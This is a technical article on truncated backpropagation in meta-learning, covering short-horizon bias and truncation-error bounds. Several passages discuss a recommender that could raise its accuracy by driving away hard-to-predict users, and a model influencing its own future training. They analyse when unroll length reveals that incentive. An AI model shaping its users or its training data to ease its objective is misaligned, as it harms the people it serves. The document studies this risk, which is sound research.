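# Truncated unrolling and how far meta-learning looks ahead

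## Unrolling, truncation and incentives over future training

Meta-learning uses machine learning to improve the learning process itself. Ordinary training, the inner loop, changes a model's weights (w) step by step to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on some data. Meta-learning adds an outer loop, which adjusts some feature of the training according to how well the inner loop turns out. The features it adjusts are called outer parameters (φ). They can be as small as a single learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each step, or as large as a learned optimizer, a neural network that replaces the usual hand-written update rule. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) also lists weighting training data and discovering new learning algorithms among the uses of meta-learning.

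One way to adjust φ is to unroll training, which means writing out successive inner updates as one long computation, and then differentiate the final loss with respect to φ. This derivative is called the meta-gradient. Training runs last many thousands of updates, and unrolling all of them is usually impractical, so researchers stop the unroll early. This is called truncation, and it leaves φ's effects on later training out of the gradient.

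Leaving out later training steps can lead the outer loop to a poor learning rate. It may also matter for safety. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, observe that a content recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, but also by changing who its users are so that their clicks are easier to predict. Changing the users improves accuracy only on later data. Ordinary training on one prediction at a time does not reward this, but an outer loop that scores training by its later results might. The length of the unroll could then determine how far ahead the rewarded effects can be.

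### A learning rate and two updates

The simplest case is the one that Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, work with: tune a learning rate α by the loss some steps later. Plain gradient descent subtracts α times the gradient g from the weights at every step. Two updates look like this:

w₁ = w₀ − αg₀

w₂ = w₁ − αg₁

The aim is an α that makes the loss at w₂ small. In the second line α appears openly, but it also works through w₁, which α has already moved, and through g₁, because the gradient at w₁ depends on where w₁ lies. Differentiating the first line gives dw₁/dα = −g₀. Differentiating the second gives

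dw₂/dα = −g₁ − (I − αH₁)g₀

Here I is the identity matrix and H₁ is the Hessian at w₁. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move away from w₁. The term −g₁ is the direct effect of α on the second update. The term with g₀ is the effect of α on the first update, as carried through the second update. Multiplying the whole expression by the gradient of the loss at w₂ gives the meta-gradient.

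For example, suppose a single weight starts at 1, the loss is ½w², and the learning rate α is 0.1. The gradient then equals the weight and the Hessian is 1, so two updates take the weight from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The second update contributes −0.9 to the derivative of the final weight with respect to α. The first contributes −1, which the second update scales by 0.9, giving another −0.9. Multiplying the sum, −1.8, by the final gradient of 0.81 gives a meta-gradient of about −1.46, which is negative, so a larger learning rate would have lowered the loss.

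The same pattern continues for any number of steps and for any smooth update rule. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, write it as a recursion, which in the present notation reads

dwₜ/dφ = Aₜ · dwₜ₋₁/dφ + Bₜ

Bₜ is the direct effect of φ on update t. Aₜ is the Jacobian of that update, the matrix of derivatives of the outgoing weights with respect to the incoming ones. For the learning rate, Bₜ is −gₜ₋₁ and Aₜ is I − αHₜ₋₁. Applying the recursion N times and multiplying by ∇L, the gradient of the loss at the final weights, gives the general meta-gradient:

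dL/dφ = ∇L · Σ J(t→N) · Bₜ, with the sum running over t = 1, 2, …, N

J(t→N) is the product of the Jacobians of all updates after t, up to and including update N. For the last update, the product is just I. Each update therefore contributes its direct effect multiplied by J(t→N), which accounts for how later training changes that effect. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) includes two further terms, one for when φ also sets the starting weights and one for when φ appears in the outer loss itself.

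### What truncation does to the sum

Shaban and colleagues run the inner loop to the end and then keep only the last K terms of the meta-gradient, those from t = N − K + 1 to N. In the example with one weight, K = 1 keeps −0.9 and drops the other −0.9, so the meta-gradient is half its true size. If that example ran longer, every update would contribute the same amount, and a window of K updates would recover K/N of the meta-gradient, so the result would have the right sign but be too small. In neural network training, the contributions differ in size and can differ in sign, and the error from truncation depends on whether the product of Jacobians shrinks or preserves the effect of an early update.

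It is more common to split the run into consecutive windows of K updates, each with its own loss and outer update. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, describe this as truncated backpropagation through time, with an outer objective that sums the losses at all steps of the run. The full meta-gradient of that objective has one term for each pair of an update and a later loss, and splitting the run keeps only the pairs that fall within the same window. A run of 1,000 updates has 500,500 such pairs, and windows of 100 keep 50,500 of them, about a tenth. Within each window, the first update is credited with its effect on 100 losses, but the last with its effect on only one.

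This error is truncation bias. Averaging over more windows does not remove it, because every window leaves out the same kind of effect. When the missing terms would have favoured settings whose benefits come later, the outer loop drifts towards settings that help early but do worse in the long run. Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias.

### The window, the horizon and carried state

The truncation window, the objective horizon and carried state are easy to confuse, partly because the literature has no common notation. For example, T means the whole inner run in Shaban and colleagues, and the number of inner steps between two outer updates in Krueger and colleagues. In *PERK* (2025), a method that treats reasoning over long texts as learning at test time, T is the final stretch of the run that backpropagation covers. From here on, K is the truncation window, the number of inner updates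 that one gradient estimate covers. N is the objective horizon, the number of inner updates over which the outer loss is defined. Carried state is whatever passes from one window to the next without a reset.

A short K and a short N cause different problems. In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules to the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates, differentiating through the whole stretch each time. K therefore equalled N, and the gradient had no truncation bias. A schedule fitted to 100 steps can still be bad for a run of 20,000, because the objective ends at step 100. With consecutive short windows, the objective covers the entire run and only the gradient estimate is biased. A better estimator can correct that bias, but it can't fix an objective that ends too early.

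Whether state carries over from one lookahead to the next is a separate choice. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues use starts each lookahead from a fixed set of weights and restores those weights afterwards, so nothing φ does in one lookahead can affect the next. In their online version, the real training run advances 10 ordinary steps for every 100 outer updates, but it does not keep the lookahead steps. Vicol and colleagues instead start each window where the last one ended. The value of φ in one window then affects the losses in later windows through the weights, although the truncated gradient contains no term for this effect.

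If state is carried over and φ changes in the middle of a run, the current weights depend partly on older values of φ, which Vicol and colleagues call hysteresis. Smaller outer steps reduce this effect but slow the outer loop. Carrying state can also help. Mehmood and colleagues show that the error of the unrolled derivative can grow before it shrinks in the early inner steps, and that starting each inner run from the previous solution skips much of this early phase. Their analysis assumes that the inner updates contract towards a single solution, which neural network training does not generally guarantee.

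In the framework of Vicol and colleagues, the state can be a model's weights or the environment in which a reinforcement learning system acts. For a recommender, its users' interests would also count as state. A model can therefore affect its future training through its own weights or through the world that supplies its data. A meta-gradient taken only through the weight updates misses the second kind of effect.

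### Why anyone truncates

The obvious reason to truncate is to save memory. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards from the final loss, so it needs the intermediate results of every update it passes through. For a model with one million weights, storing the weights alone takes ten billion numbers over a run of 10,000 updates, compared with a hundred million over a window of 100. Kemaev and colleagues also count the activations (the intermediate outputs of the network's layers) and the optimizer's state, and the total grows in proportion to the number of unrolled steps. They cut memory use more than tenfold in some setups by reorganizing the differentiation, without approximating the gradient.

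That helps, but compute and memory still grow with the number of inner steps. *NoiseRater* (2026), which meta-learns the value of different noise samples in training a diffusion model, reports that each additional inner step adds roughly 3 GPU-hours over 2,000 outer updates. Even with the method of Kemaev and colleagues, the activations of all inner steps have to stay in memory until the backward pass. The main experiments there unroll five steps. *PERK* saves memory by running every inner step but storing the computation only for the last few, which makes the meta-gradients slightly less accurate.

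Memory limits alone would not force truncation, because checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the rest when needed. According to Shaban and colleagues, storage then grows with the square root of the run's length, and computing time roughly doubles. A run of 10,000 updates would need around 100 stored states, as many as a truncation window of 100 updates, and the gradient would still be exact.

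Checkpointing does not shorten the wait for each outer update. A full unroll yields one outer update per training run, and Wu and colleagues note that gradient-based meta-optimization can require thousands of outer updates. At 1,000 outer updates and 10,000 inner steps per run, full unrolling takes ten million inner steps. Windows of 100 steps allow the same number of outer updates in 100,000 inner steps, or ten runs. Wu and colleagues reach horizons of thousands of steps by computing derivatives forwards, alongside training, which avoids storing its history. But the computation this takes grows with the number of outer parameters. They had two, while a learned optimizer can have as many parameters as the model it trains. Long unrolls also tend to produce gradients that explode or become chaotic, so a longer window is not always better, even with unlimited hardware.

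On the hyperparameter and meta-learning tasks that Shaban and colleagues tried, backpropagating through only a few steps often did about as well as using the exact gradient, in half the computing time.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed to a learner, or pursued by it. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, whether or not any system discovers that behaviour. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

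If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. Training only on the accuracy of the current prediction hides this incentive, because the updates don't connect today's recommendation with tomorrow's users. Adding an outer loop may reveal the incentive, but the system may never pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to learn which recommendations make people leave, or because there are easier gains elsewhere. The absence of the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues built test environments simple enough to distinguish a hidden incentive from a revealed one that the learner was too weak to exploit, since in both cases the system behaves the same way. Even when the incentive is hidden, a recommender may still drive users away by accident.

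A standard policy gradient, the usual way to train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on reward, makes actions that led to high reward more likely and treats all later training of that policy as fixed. A gradient taken through the updates accounts for how the current parameters change that later training. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this gradient has three terms: the standard one, one for the effect of the current parameters on the policy's own later versions, and one for their effect on how other agents learn.

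On the definitions above, N and carried state affect whether an incentive to influence later training is present. If the outer loss ends at step 100, or if everything resets there, an effect that arrives at step 500 cannot raise performance. K affects whether the incentive is revealed, since a truncated meta-gradient has no term for effects that arrive after the window ends. This would make K the natural limit on how far ahead meta-learning looks.

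Some outer loops have no truncation length K. Population-based training runs many copies of a model in parallel and, after a fixed number of inner steps called the interval, overwrites the worst fifth of them with the weights and settings of the best fifth. It doesn't differentiate through the updates, and the copied weights carry the effects of earlier training into the next interval. So is it K or the other parts of the procedure that determines how far ahead training rewards a system for influencing its own later training?

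## Why short look-ahead favours immediate gains

An outer loss that covers too few training steps can be misleading even when the meta-gradient is exact. Wu and colleagues showed why by choosing learning rates for a problem simple enough to solve analytically.

### The noisy quadratic

The noisy quadratic problem has a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum where every weight is zero. Each weight wᵢ has its own curvature hᵢ, and the bowl is steeper in directions where hᵢ is larger. At each update, the learner computes its gradient from a copy of the bowl that has the same curvature but a minimum shifted in each direction by a random amount with variance σᵢ². The shift represents minibatch noise, the error that comes from estimating a gradient on a small random sample of the data.

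Neural network losses are not quadratic, but Wu and colleagues consider their quadratic model a good proxy because optimizers that repeatedly minimize a quadratic approximation to the loss can train networks in orders of magnitude fewer updates. This suggests that much of the difficulty of training comes from features that a quadratic already has. They also assume that the noise in one direction of curvature is uncorrelated with the noise in the others, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

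Let Aᵢ be the mean squared distance of weight wᵢ from the minimum. The expected loss is then

½ Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

No learning rate can reduce the part that contains σᵢ², so comparisons between learning rates depend only on Aᵢ. One update of gradient descent without momentum turns Aᵢ into

(1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ²

The first term is the progress the update makes by pulling the weight towards the minimum, and the pull is stronger in steep directions. The second term is the noise the update adds, which grows with the square of the learning rate and is also larger in steep directions.

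The greedy learning rate is the one that minimizes the expected loss after the very next update. Setting the derivative of that loss to zero gives

α* = Σ hᵢ²Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

Wu and colleagues credit this formula to Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2013) and extend it to momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The formula squares the curvatures in its numerator and cubes them in its denominator, so steep directions largely determine the greedy rate, even when most of the remaining loss lies in shallow ones.

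### When looking one step ahead is enough

Suppose first that there is only one direction. The greedy rate simplifies to A / h(A + σ²), and Wu and colleagues prove that using it at every update gives the lowest possible loss at every later step, however long the run. Their proof works backwards from the end. Under the best possible schedule, k further updates turn A into

Aσ² / (kA + σ²)

This quantity rises with A, so a smaller distance now always means a smaller distance later, and accepting a worse position now gains nothing. The same holds in many dimensions if they all have the same curvature and noise, because every direction then evolves in the same way and a single number still describes the state of training.

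The other easy case is a quadratic without noise. Choosing both the learning rate and the momentum greedily gives the same updates as conjugate gradient, a classical method that reaches the lowest loss possible for a gradient-based optimizer at every iteration. Wu and colleagues take this equivalence from Martens and Grosse (2015), and in their own noiseless experiment the greedy schedule matched the one optimized for the long run. They conclude that short-horizon bias does not occur without noise.

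That conclusion depends on being able to choose the momentum as well. If only the learning rate can be chosen, immediate and later gains can conflict even without noise. Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. A learning rate of 1 followed by a learning rate of 100 brings both weights exactly to zero from any starting point, since the first update eliminates the error in the steep direction and the second eliminates it in the shallow one. Greedy learning rates generally don't reach zero in two updates, because each is a compromise between the two directions. The 1-then-100 schedule is fragile, since any small error left in the steep direction grows 99-fold at the second update, but it shows that the conflict arises when the same learning rate has to be used for directions with different curvatures.

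### A steep direction and a shallow one

Noise makes the conflict much harder to avoid. The following example uses made-up numbers but follows Wu and colleagues' rule that the noise variance σᵢ² equals 1/hᵢ. The steep direction has curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a mean squared distance of 0.5 from the minimum. The shallow direction has curvature 0.01, noise variance 100 and a mean squared distance of 1,000. Excluding the irreducible part, the loss starts at 0.25 in the steep direction and 5 in the shallow one.

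The greedy formula gives a rate of 0.6/1.5011, or about 0.4. The shallow direction accounts for 95% of the loss but contributes only 0.1 of the 0.6 in the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator. The steep direction alone would give a rate of 0.33.

After one update at a rate of 0.4, the loss falls to 0.17 in the steep direction and to 4.96 in the shallow one, 5.13 in total. A rate of 1 reduces the loss in the shallow direction further, to 4.90, but it adds so much noise that the loss in the steep direction doubles to 0.50 and the total rises to 5.40. An outer loop with a horizon of one update would choose 0.4, which is correct for the next step.

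If each rate is kept fixed, the rate of 1 gives a lower loss than the rate of 0.4 from the seventh update onward. After 100 updates, the rate of 0.4 leaves a loss of 2.37, nearly all of it in the shallow direction, where the weight has covered only about a third of the distance to the minimum. The rate of 1 leaves a loss of 1.17, of which 0.67 is in the shallow direction and 0.50 comes from noise in the steep direction. The higher rate's extra loss from noise appears at the first update and does not grow, while its advantage in the shallow direction builds up over many updates.

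| Learning rate | Loss after 1 update | Loss after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout | 5.13 | 2.37 |
| Greedy, recalculated at every update | 5.13 | about 3.6 |
| 1 throughout | 5.40 | 1.17 |
| 1 for 90 updates, then 1/2, 1/3, … 1/11 | 5.40 | 0.83 |

Recalculating the greedy rate at every update gives a worse result than either fixed rate. Once the steep direction has settled, there is less to gain there but just as much noise to avoid, so the greedy rate falls to about 0.19 by the tenth update and keeps falling. The shallow direction then barely moves. The best of these schedules keeps the rate high for most of the run and cuts it at the end. This works because the last ten updates are enough to remove the noise in the steep direction, while progress in the shallow direction takes longer.

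Wu and colleagues find the same pattern on a larger scale, in a noisy quadratic with 1,000 dimensions. They compared three ways of choosing the learning rate and momentum over 250 updates. A schedule optimized for the loss at the final update reached a loss of 4.25. A fixed learning rate and momentum, also tuned for the final update, reached 42.19, and the greedy schedule reached 63.86, about 15 times the loss of the optimized schedule. Early on, the optimized schedule kept the learning rate high and made progress in the shallow directions but almost none in the 50 steepest. It began to lower the rate after 50 updates, and the total loss then fell sharply.

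The size of that gap depends partly on the set-up. The curvatures came from a distribution that gives conjugate gradient its worst-case performance, so greedy learning rates may do better on a typical problem. The experiment also capped the learning rate, because otherwise the optimized schedule let the loss grow very large for a while before bringing it down again, which would be unstable on realistic problems.

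Looking a little further ahead does not necessarily help. On the same 1,000-dimensional problem, small learning rates gave the lowest loss after various numbers of updates at a fixed rate, but larger ones did better after 50 more updates at a decaying rate. The two sets of loss curves showed little visible relation. Noise hides much of the progress made at a high learning rate until the rate comes down, so a look-ahead that stops before then measures the noise but misses that progress.

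### From the quadratic to neural networks

For neural networks, Wu and colleagues ran an idealized form of gradient-based meta-optimization that takes far too much computation for practical use. They tuned only two outer parameters at a time and ran the outer loop for thousands of steps, so that any failure would come from the objective rather than an incomplete search. In early trials, a poorly optimized outer loop sometimes got stuck on settings that happened to work well. They consider this dangerous to rely on, because a better outer optimizer would then make training worse.

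The first experiment fitted decay schedules for a small network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The learning rate at step t was

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

and the outer loop chose the initial rate α₀ and the exponent β, which controls how fast the rate falls. Of the four horizons they tried, the shortest, 100 steps, led to a β more than a hundred times as large as the longest, 20,000 steps. Some arithmetic shows why that matters. To halve the learning rate within 100 steps, β has to be about 35. By step 5,000 the same β has divided the rate by 2³⁵, or roughly 34 billion, and the network has long since stopped learning.

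When they trained the network for 20,000 steps with each schedule, the 100-step schedule ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the 20,000-step one. Short-horizon schedules generally led at first, but longer-horizon ones overtook them later. Test error differed less, although the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained and the 1,000-step schedule was still noticeably worse than the longer ones. The outer loop had some difficulty at the 20,000-step horizon, so they picked the schedules by evaluating the objective on a large random sample of settings. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the outer optimizer finding the best point.

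The second experiment adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, looking ahead five steps. It used a similar network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The learning rate quickly fell to a very small value from widely different starting values, and training became much slower than with a hand-tuned fixed rate.

Noise drives the bias, but removing it from the look-ahead makes its prediction wrong even for the next step, which is a different error from looking too few steps ahead. When Wu and colleagues tried this by using a single minibatch for all five steps, the learning rates became so large that training turned unstable. The example with two directions shows how this can happen. Without the noise terms, the greedy rate for the first update is 1.2 instead of 0.4, and the rate for the second is 5.7. On the real, noisy problem,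 any fixed rate above 2 makes the steep direction diverge.

They suggest two other remedies. One is to use large batches or variance reduction, which lower the noise in the actual training as well as in the look-ahead. The other is preconditioning, which rescales the updates so that the curvature is more even. Both aim to bring training closer to the cases in which greedy choices are optimal. They leave open whether any existing optimizer gets close enough to those cases.

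The same problem can affect a learned optimizer that has no learning-rate parameter, because its update rule can still contain a schedule. Adagrad, a widely used hand-written optimizer, lowers its step size over time because it sums squared gradients instead of averaging them. Wu and colleagues therefore expect a learned optimizer trained on short runs to pick up a schedule that suits short runs. A related problem persists in work on learned optimizers. According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), meta-training that restarts every inner problem from random weights is biased towards the early steps.

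### How general the bias is

The general claim rests on limited evidence from a quadratic with hand-picked curvatures, two small networks and two optimizer settings. Wu and colleagues exclude few-shot learning from it, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples. The inner run in that setting is short, so a short objective is correct.

Later experiments suggest that the harm from a short window varies widely between problems. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) describes a method that tunes the learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) while the network trains. One of the baselines computed exact gradients through the last five updates, once every ten updates, and never restarted training. To measure the effect of the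 short window, Clarke and colleagues shortened the training runs until they could differentiate through a whole run, then compared the two approaches from 60 random starting settings.

On small regression problems with runs of 200 updates, the full horizon lowered the mean squared test error from about 30 to 14 on the UCI Energy dataset and from about 100 to 49 on UCI Power. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, since the full-horizon method had 30 times as much on these problems. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, runs lasted 1,000 updates and the mean test loss was 0.45 with or without the full horizon, even though the full-horizon method had 50 times as much computation.

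Clarke and colleagues suspect that the regression problems resemble the noisy quadratic, whereas the loss surface of a harder problem has many local optima of similar quality. A longer look-ahead might then only lead the outer loop to a different one. They did not test this directly.

With normal-length runs, the longer window could do worse. On UCI Energy with all 4,000 updates, differentiating through the entire run gave a mean error of 5.2, against 0.93 for the five-step window. The full-horizon version made only 30 outer updates, each of which required a new training run, while the short-window version made 400 within a single run. The full-horizon version also had to keep its settings constant throughout each run, so it could not produce a schedule. On Fashion-MNIST, a window of 200 updates with the same total computation as the five-step window was also slightly worse, at 0.400 against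 0.386.

These results show that a biased gradient used often can beat an unbiased one used rarely. They are weaker evidence about how much harm the bias itself does, because the number of outer updates changed along with the window. Clarke and colleagues conclude that short-horizon bias is one factor among many in choosing a method, which seems right for someone with a fixed budget. Their runs also started from random settings that were often very poor. Keeping such settings fixed gave a mean error of 24 on UCI Energy. Moving away from a very bad learning rate helps both immediately and in the long run, so even an outer loop with a short window can do well in these runs.

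Another of their results fits Wu and colleagues' warning about poor outer optimization. On Fashion-MNIST, their main method, which approximates the meta-gradient, did slightly better than the exact gradient over the same five steps (0.369 against 0.386). They suppose that errors in the approximation kept the outer loop from moving so directly toward the short-horizon optimum. If so, a more accurate gradient would make the result worse as long as the horizon stays short.

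### Settings that change the speed and settings that change the destination

Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, propose a reason for the variation. They argue that a learning rate mainly affects how fast training approaches a solution, while weight decay or data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as rotations) alters the solution itself. Short-horizon bias has mostly appeared with settings that affect speed, and they cite earlier studies that tuned settings that alter the solution with a short look-ahead and reported no such problem.

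The paper's own test used a toy problem with two stages. A network trained first on digits rotated by random angles around some average, then on digits rotated by about 90 degrees. The outer loop had to find the average angle for the first stage, starting from 45 degrees. A method that differentiated through a single step of the second stage, and used an approximation for the first, reached 87.6% test accuracy in about 30 minutes. Backpropagation through all 1,000 steps of both stages reached 88.0% in about 20 hours, but only 83.4% when limited to the short method's computing time. Using the correct angle from the start gave 88.3%, and leaving it at 45 degrees gave 80.1%.

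The test is easy for the short method because an angle close to 90 degrees makes the first stage more useful whether one looks one step ahead or a thousand. Raghu and colleagues also state that their algorithm cannot tune pre-training learning rates. It relies on a formula for how the fully trained solution shifts when a setting changes, and a learning rate doesn't shift that solution. Their results are therefore evidence about augmentation and task weights, not about Wu and colleagues' findings on learning rates.

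Settings also don't divide cleanly into those that affect how fast a network learns and those that affect where training ends up. With noisy gradients, a fixed learning rate influences the final result too. In the example above, the loss in the steep direction settles at 0.125 with a rate of 0.4 and at 0.50 with a rate of 1, however long training continues. Settings such as weight decay can affect how quickly a network learns as well as what it finally learns, and few training runs last long enough for only the end point to matter. Clarke and colleagues note of their own method that optimizer settings should in theory have no effect on the optimal weights, but that the weights at the end of a finite run certainly depend on them.

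A short look-ahead changes which option is chosen only when immediate and later gains conflict, so that the ranking of the options changes with the horizon. In the two-direction example, it picks the wrong learning rate because 0.4 is better than 1 for the first six updates and worse from the seventh onwards. It finds the right rotation angle because that angle is better at every horizon. When the ranking does change, the damage depends on how large the later gains are compared with the immediate ones. Whether a setting controls speed or destination is a useful clue to whether the ranking will change, but it doesn't settle the question.

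The same condition applies when the outer loop trains a policy that can influence its own future training. The recommender, for example, can drive away its least predictable users. If the recommendations that do this also best predict today's clicks, even the shortest objective rewards those recommendations. If they reduce accuracy today and help only by making tomorrow's audience easier to predict, an objective that ends today penalizes them. A short N therefore removes the reward only for influence that reduces current performance.

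When the full training run of N steps is long and the unrolled window of K steps is short, the error from truncation shrinks as K grows, provided that the effect of an early update fades steadily.

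## How long an update's effect lasts

How much a truncated meta-gradient leaves out depends on the window length K and on how quickly an update's effect fades. In the simplest case, each later inner step multiplies that effect by the same number, the retention factor ρ. The effect drops below half its original size after seven steps if ρ is 0.9, and after 69 steps if ρ is 0.99. If ρ is above 1, the effect grows.

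### A cost now and a return later

An example with made-up numbers shows how K and ρ interact. An act has a penalty of c at the current step and a benefit of bρᵏ⁻¹ at the k-th later step. For the recommender, the act could be a suggestion that is slightly less accurate today but drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. If a tenth of the users still away come back at each step, ρ is 0.9.

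A window that covers K later steps credits the act with

−c + b(1 − ρᴷ)/(1 − ρ)

The table gives this credit for c = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Later steps in the window (K) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 4 | −0.63 | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| 5 | −0.61 | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| 6 | −0.61 | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| 7 | −0.60 | +0.04 | +0.90 |
| 100 | −0.60 | +1.00 | about 27,600 |

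With ρ = 0.9 the act is worth doing, because its returns add up to 2, twice its cost. Over a window of six later steps the returns are still less than the cost, so the gradient discourages the act. A window of seven reverses the sign. With ρ = 0.5 the returns add up to only 0.4, so the act is never worth doing, and truncation does no harm because every window gives the right sign. With ρ = 1.1 the returns exceed the cost from K = 5 and soon become much larger than everything else in the gradient.

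When ρ is below 1, the act has a net benefit in the long run if b/(1 − ρ) is larger than c. The returns within a window exceed c only once ρᴷ falls below 1 − c(1 − ρ)/b. The number of later steps needed therefore depends on both the size of the returns and how slowly they arrive. If b is 0.02 and ρ is 0.99, the returns still add up to 2, but the window must include 69 later steps instead of seven.

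Consecutive windows raise the threshold further, because updates near the end of a window get little credit. Suppose an outer parameter makes the learner perform the act at every update, with ρ = 0.9. In a window of 17 updates, the first act gets credit for 16 later steps and the last gets credit for none. The average credit is negative in any window shorter than 17 updates, although a single act needs only seven later steps for its credit to be positive.

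### Cut-offs and discount factors

Reinforcement learning usually limits foresight with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. It multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, so more distant rewards count for less, though their weight never reaches zero. In the toy example, discounting makes the act worth −c + bγ/(1 − γρ). With ρ = 0.9, this value changes sign at a γ of about 0.91, going from −0.05 at γ = 0.9 to +0.31 at γ = 0.95.

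A window and a discount factor can lead to the same decision about this act, but they can lead to different decisions when the return arrives all at once. Suppose the act gives an immediate reward of −1 and a single positive reward 50 steps later. A window of 49 later steps counts none of the positive reward, however large it is. A discount factor of 0.9 counts about half a per cent of it, so a reward of 200 is enough to outweigh the −1. A window of 50 later steps counts the positive reward in full, just as it would count a reward at the next step.

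When an update's effect grows, a window still gives a finite total, though it may be enormous, while a discount factor gives one only if γρ is below 1. At ρ = 1.1, that holds for γ = 0.9 but not for γ = 0.95.

### A bound that shrinks with the window

In the toy example, a window of K later steps misses returns worth bρᴷ/(1 − ρ), so each extra step shrinks the error by the same proportion. Shaban and colleagues prove a bound of this form for inner loops that use gradient descent. They assume that the inner loss has a curvature of at least h in every direction, and that the learning rate α is no larger than one divided by the greatest curvature. A gradient step then multiplies any earlier effect by at most 1 − αh, which plays the part of ρ. The error in the truncated meta-gradient is at most

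ρᴷ/(1 − ρ) · ‖∇L‖ · M

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient of the final loss, and M is the size of the largest direct effect among the updates outside the window.

How useful this is depends on the curvature. Making the bound a thousand times smaller takes 66 steps if ρ is 0.9 and almost 690 if ρ is 0.99. In the two-direction noisy quadratic, where the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, ρ is 0.99 even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. The steep direction then loses the effect of an earlier update in one step, but a single ρ has to describe the slowest direction, which here keeps 99% of the effect after each step.

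Neural network losses do not curve upwards in every direction, so Shaban and colleagues also give a version of the bound that requires upward curvature only around the last steps of the run. Earlier steps may then amplify an effect by up to a factor of two each. The bound gains a factor of 2 to the power N − K + 1 and loses the division by 1 − ρ. For a run of 100 updates with ρ = 0.9, the number multiplying ‖∇L‖ and M stays above 1 until K reaches 88. The bound still falls exponentially with K, but it is too loose to be of much use for a window of five or ten steps.

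A small error can still flip the sign of a gradient that is close to zero, as happens between K = 6 and K = 7 in the toy example. Shaban and colleagues prove that under further conditions even a one-step window gives a direction that lowers the outer loss. The inner run must be long, its learning rate small and the problem free of noise, and any direct effect of φ on the outer loss must not oppose its effect through training too strongly.

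They use a counterexample that closely resembles the toy example to show that the guarantee fails without this last condition. The inner loop moves a weight w towards φ, and the outer loss is ½w² plus a penalty on φ itself, for instance ½(φ − 1)². After a long inner run w equals φ, so the outer loss is lowest at φ = 0.5. As in the toy example, a truncated gradient includes all of the immediate effect, here the penalty, but only a share 1 − ρᴷ of the delayed effect through training. With an inner learning rate of 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the outer loop settles at φ ≈ 0.91 with a one-step window and φ ≈ 0.61 with a ten-step window.

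### What happens without enough curvature

In one experiment, Shaban and colleagues trained a network for 50 inner steps to recognize handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, given one example of each. They did this with and without a term that added curvature to the inner loss by pulling every weight towards a learned centre. The error of the truncated gradient fell exponentially as K grew only when the term was included. They conclude that the curvature assumption is essential for exponential decay in practice.

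Weak curvature may not be enough either. Another experiment trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of digits, half of them with corrupted labels, while the outer loop learned a weight for each image. This problem met every condition for exact convergence except one on the rank of the direct-effect matrix. The outer loop still stalled at points where the exact meta-gradient was not zero, and that gradient shrank only slowly as K grew.

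The size of ρ may be part of the reason. The set-up guarantees a curvature of only 0.002 in every direction, which comes from a small penalty on the weights. At the learning rate of 1 that they used, this gives ρ = 0.998, and 100 steps reduce an effect only to 82% of its original size. But the flattest directions may have had little influence on the outer loss, in which case the rank condition is the more likely explanation.

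Truncation reduced accuracy much less than it distorted the gradient. Test accuracy on the digits was 87.50% with a one-step window, 88.05% with five steps and 88.33% with all 100. In image recognition with small subsets of CIFAR-100, the one-step gradient sometimes pointed more than 90 degrees away from the exact one, but final accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 34.7% for the exact gradient. These problems were small, chosen so that the exact gradient was feasible to compute.

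Shortening the inner run lowered accuracy on Omniglot more than shortening the window did. After 15,000 outer updates, accuracy was 97.7% with a one-step window on a 50-step run and 96.6% with an inner run of only one step.

### A two-step window chosen by experiment

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes exponential decay instead of proving it. Its outer parameters are the weights of a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after each action. A robot policy practises on sequences of these predictions, and the outer loop adjusts the world model so that the policy scores higher in a separate simulator after one practice update. The convergence proof assumes that the truncation bias is at most Bρᴷ, where B is a constant and ρ is below 1.

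The bound does not justify their choice of K = 2. With their cautious estimates of about 0.8 for both B and ρ, the bias term in the guarantee is 0.79 at K = 2, while the noise term after 10,000 outer updates is only 0.007. With the same estimates, the bias term would not drop below the noise term until K = 13.

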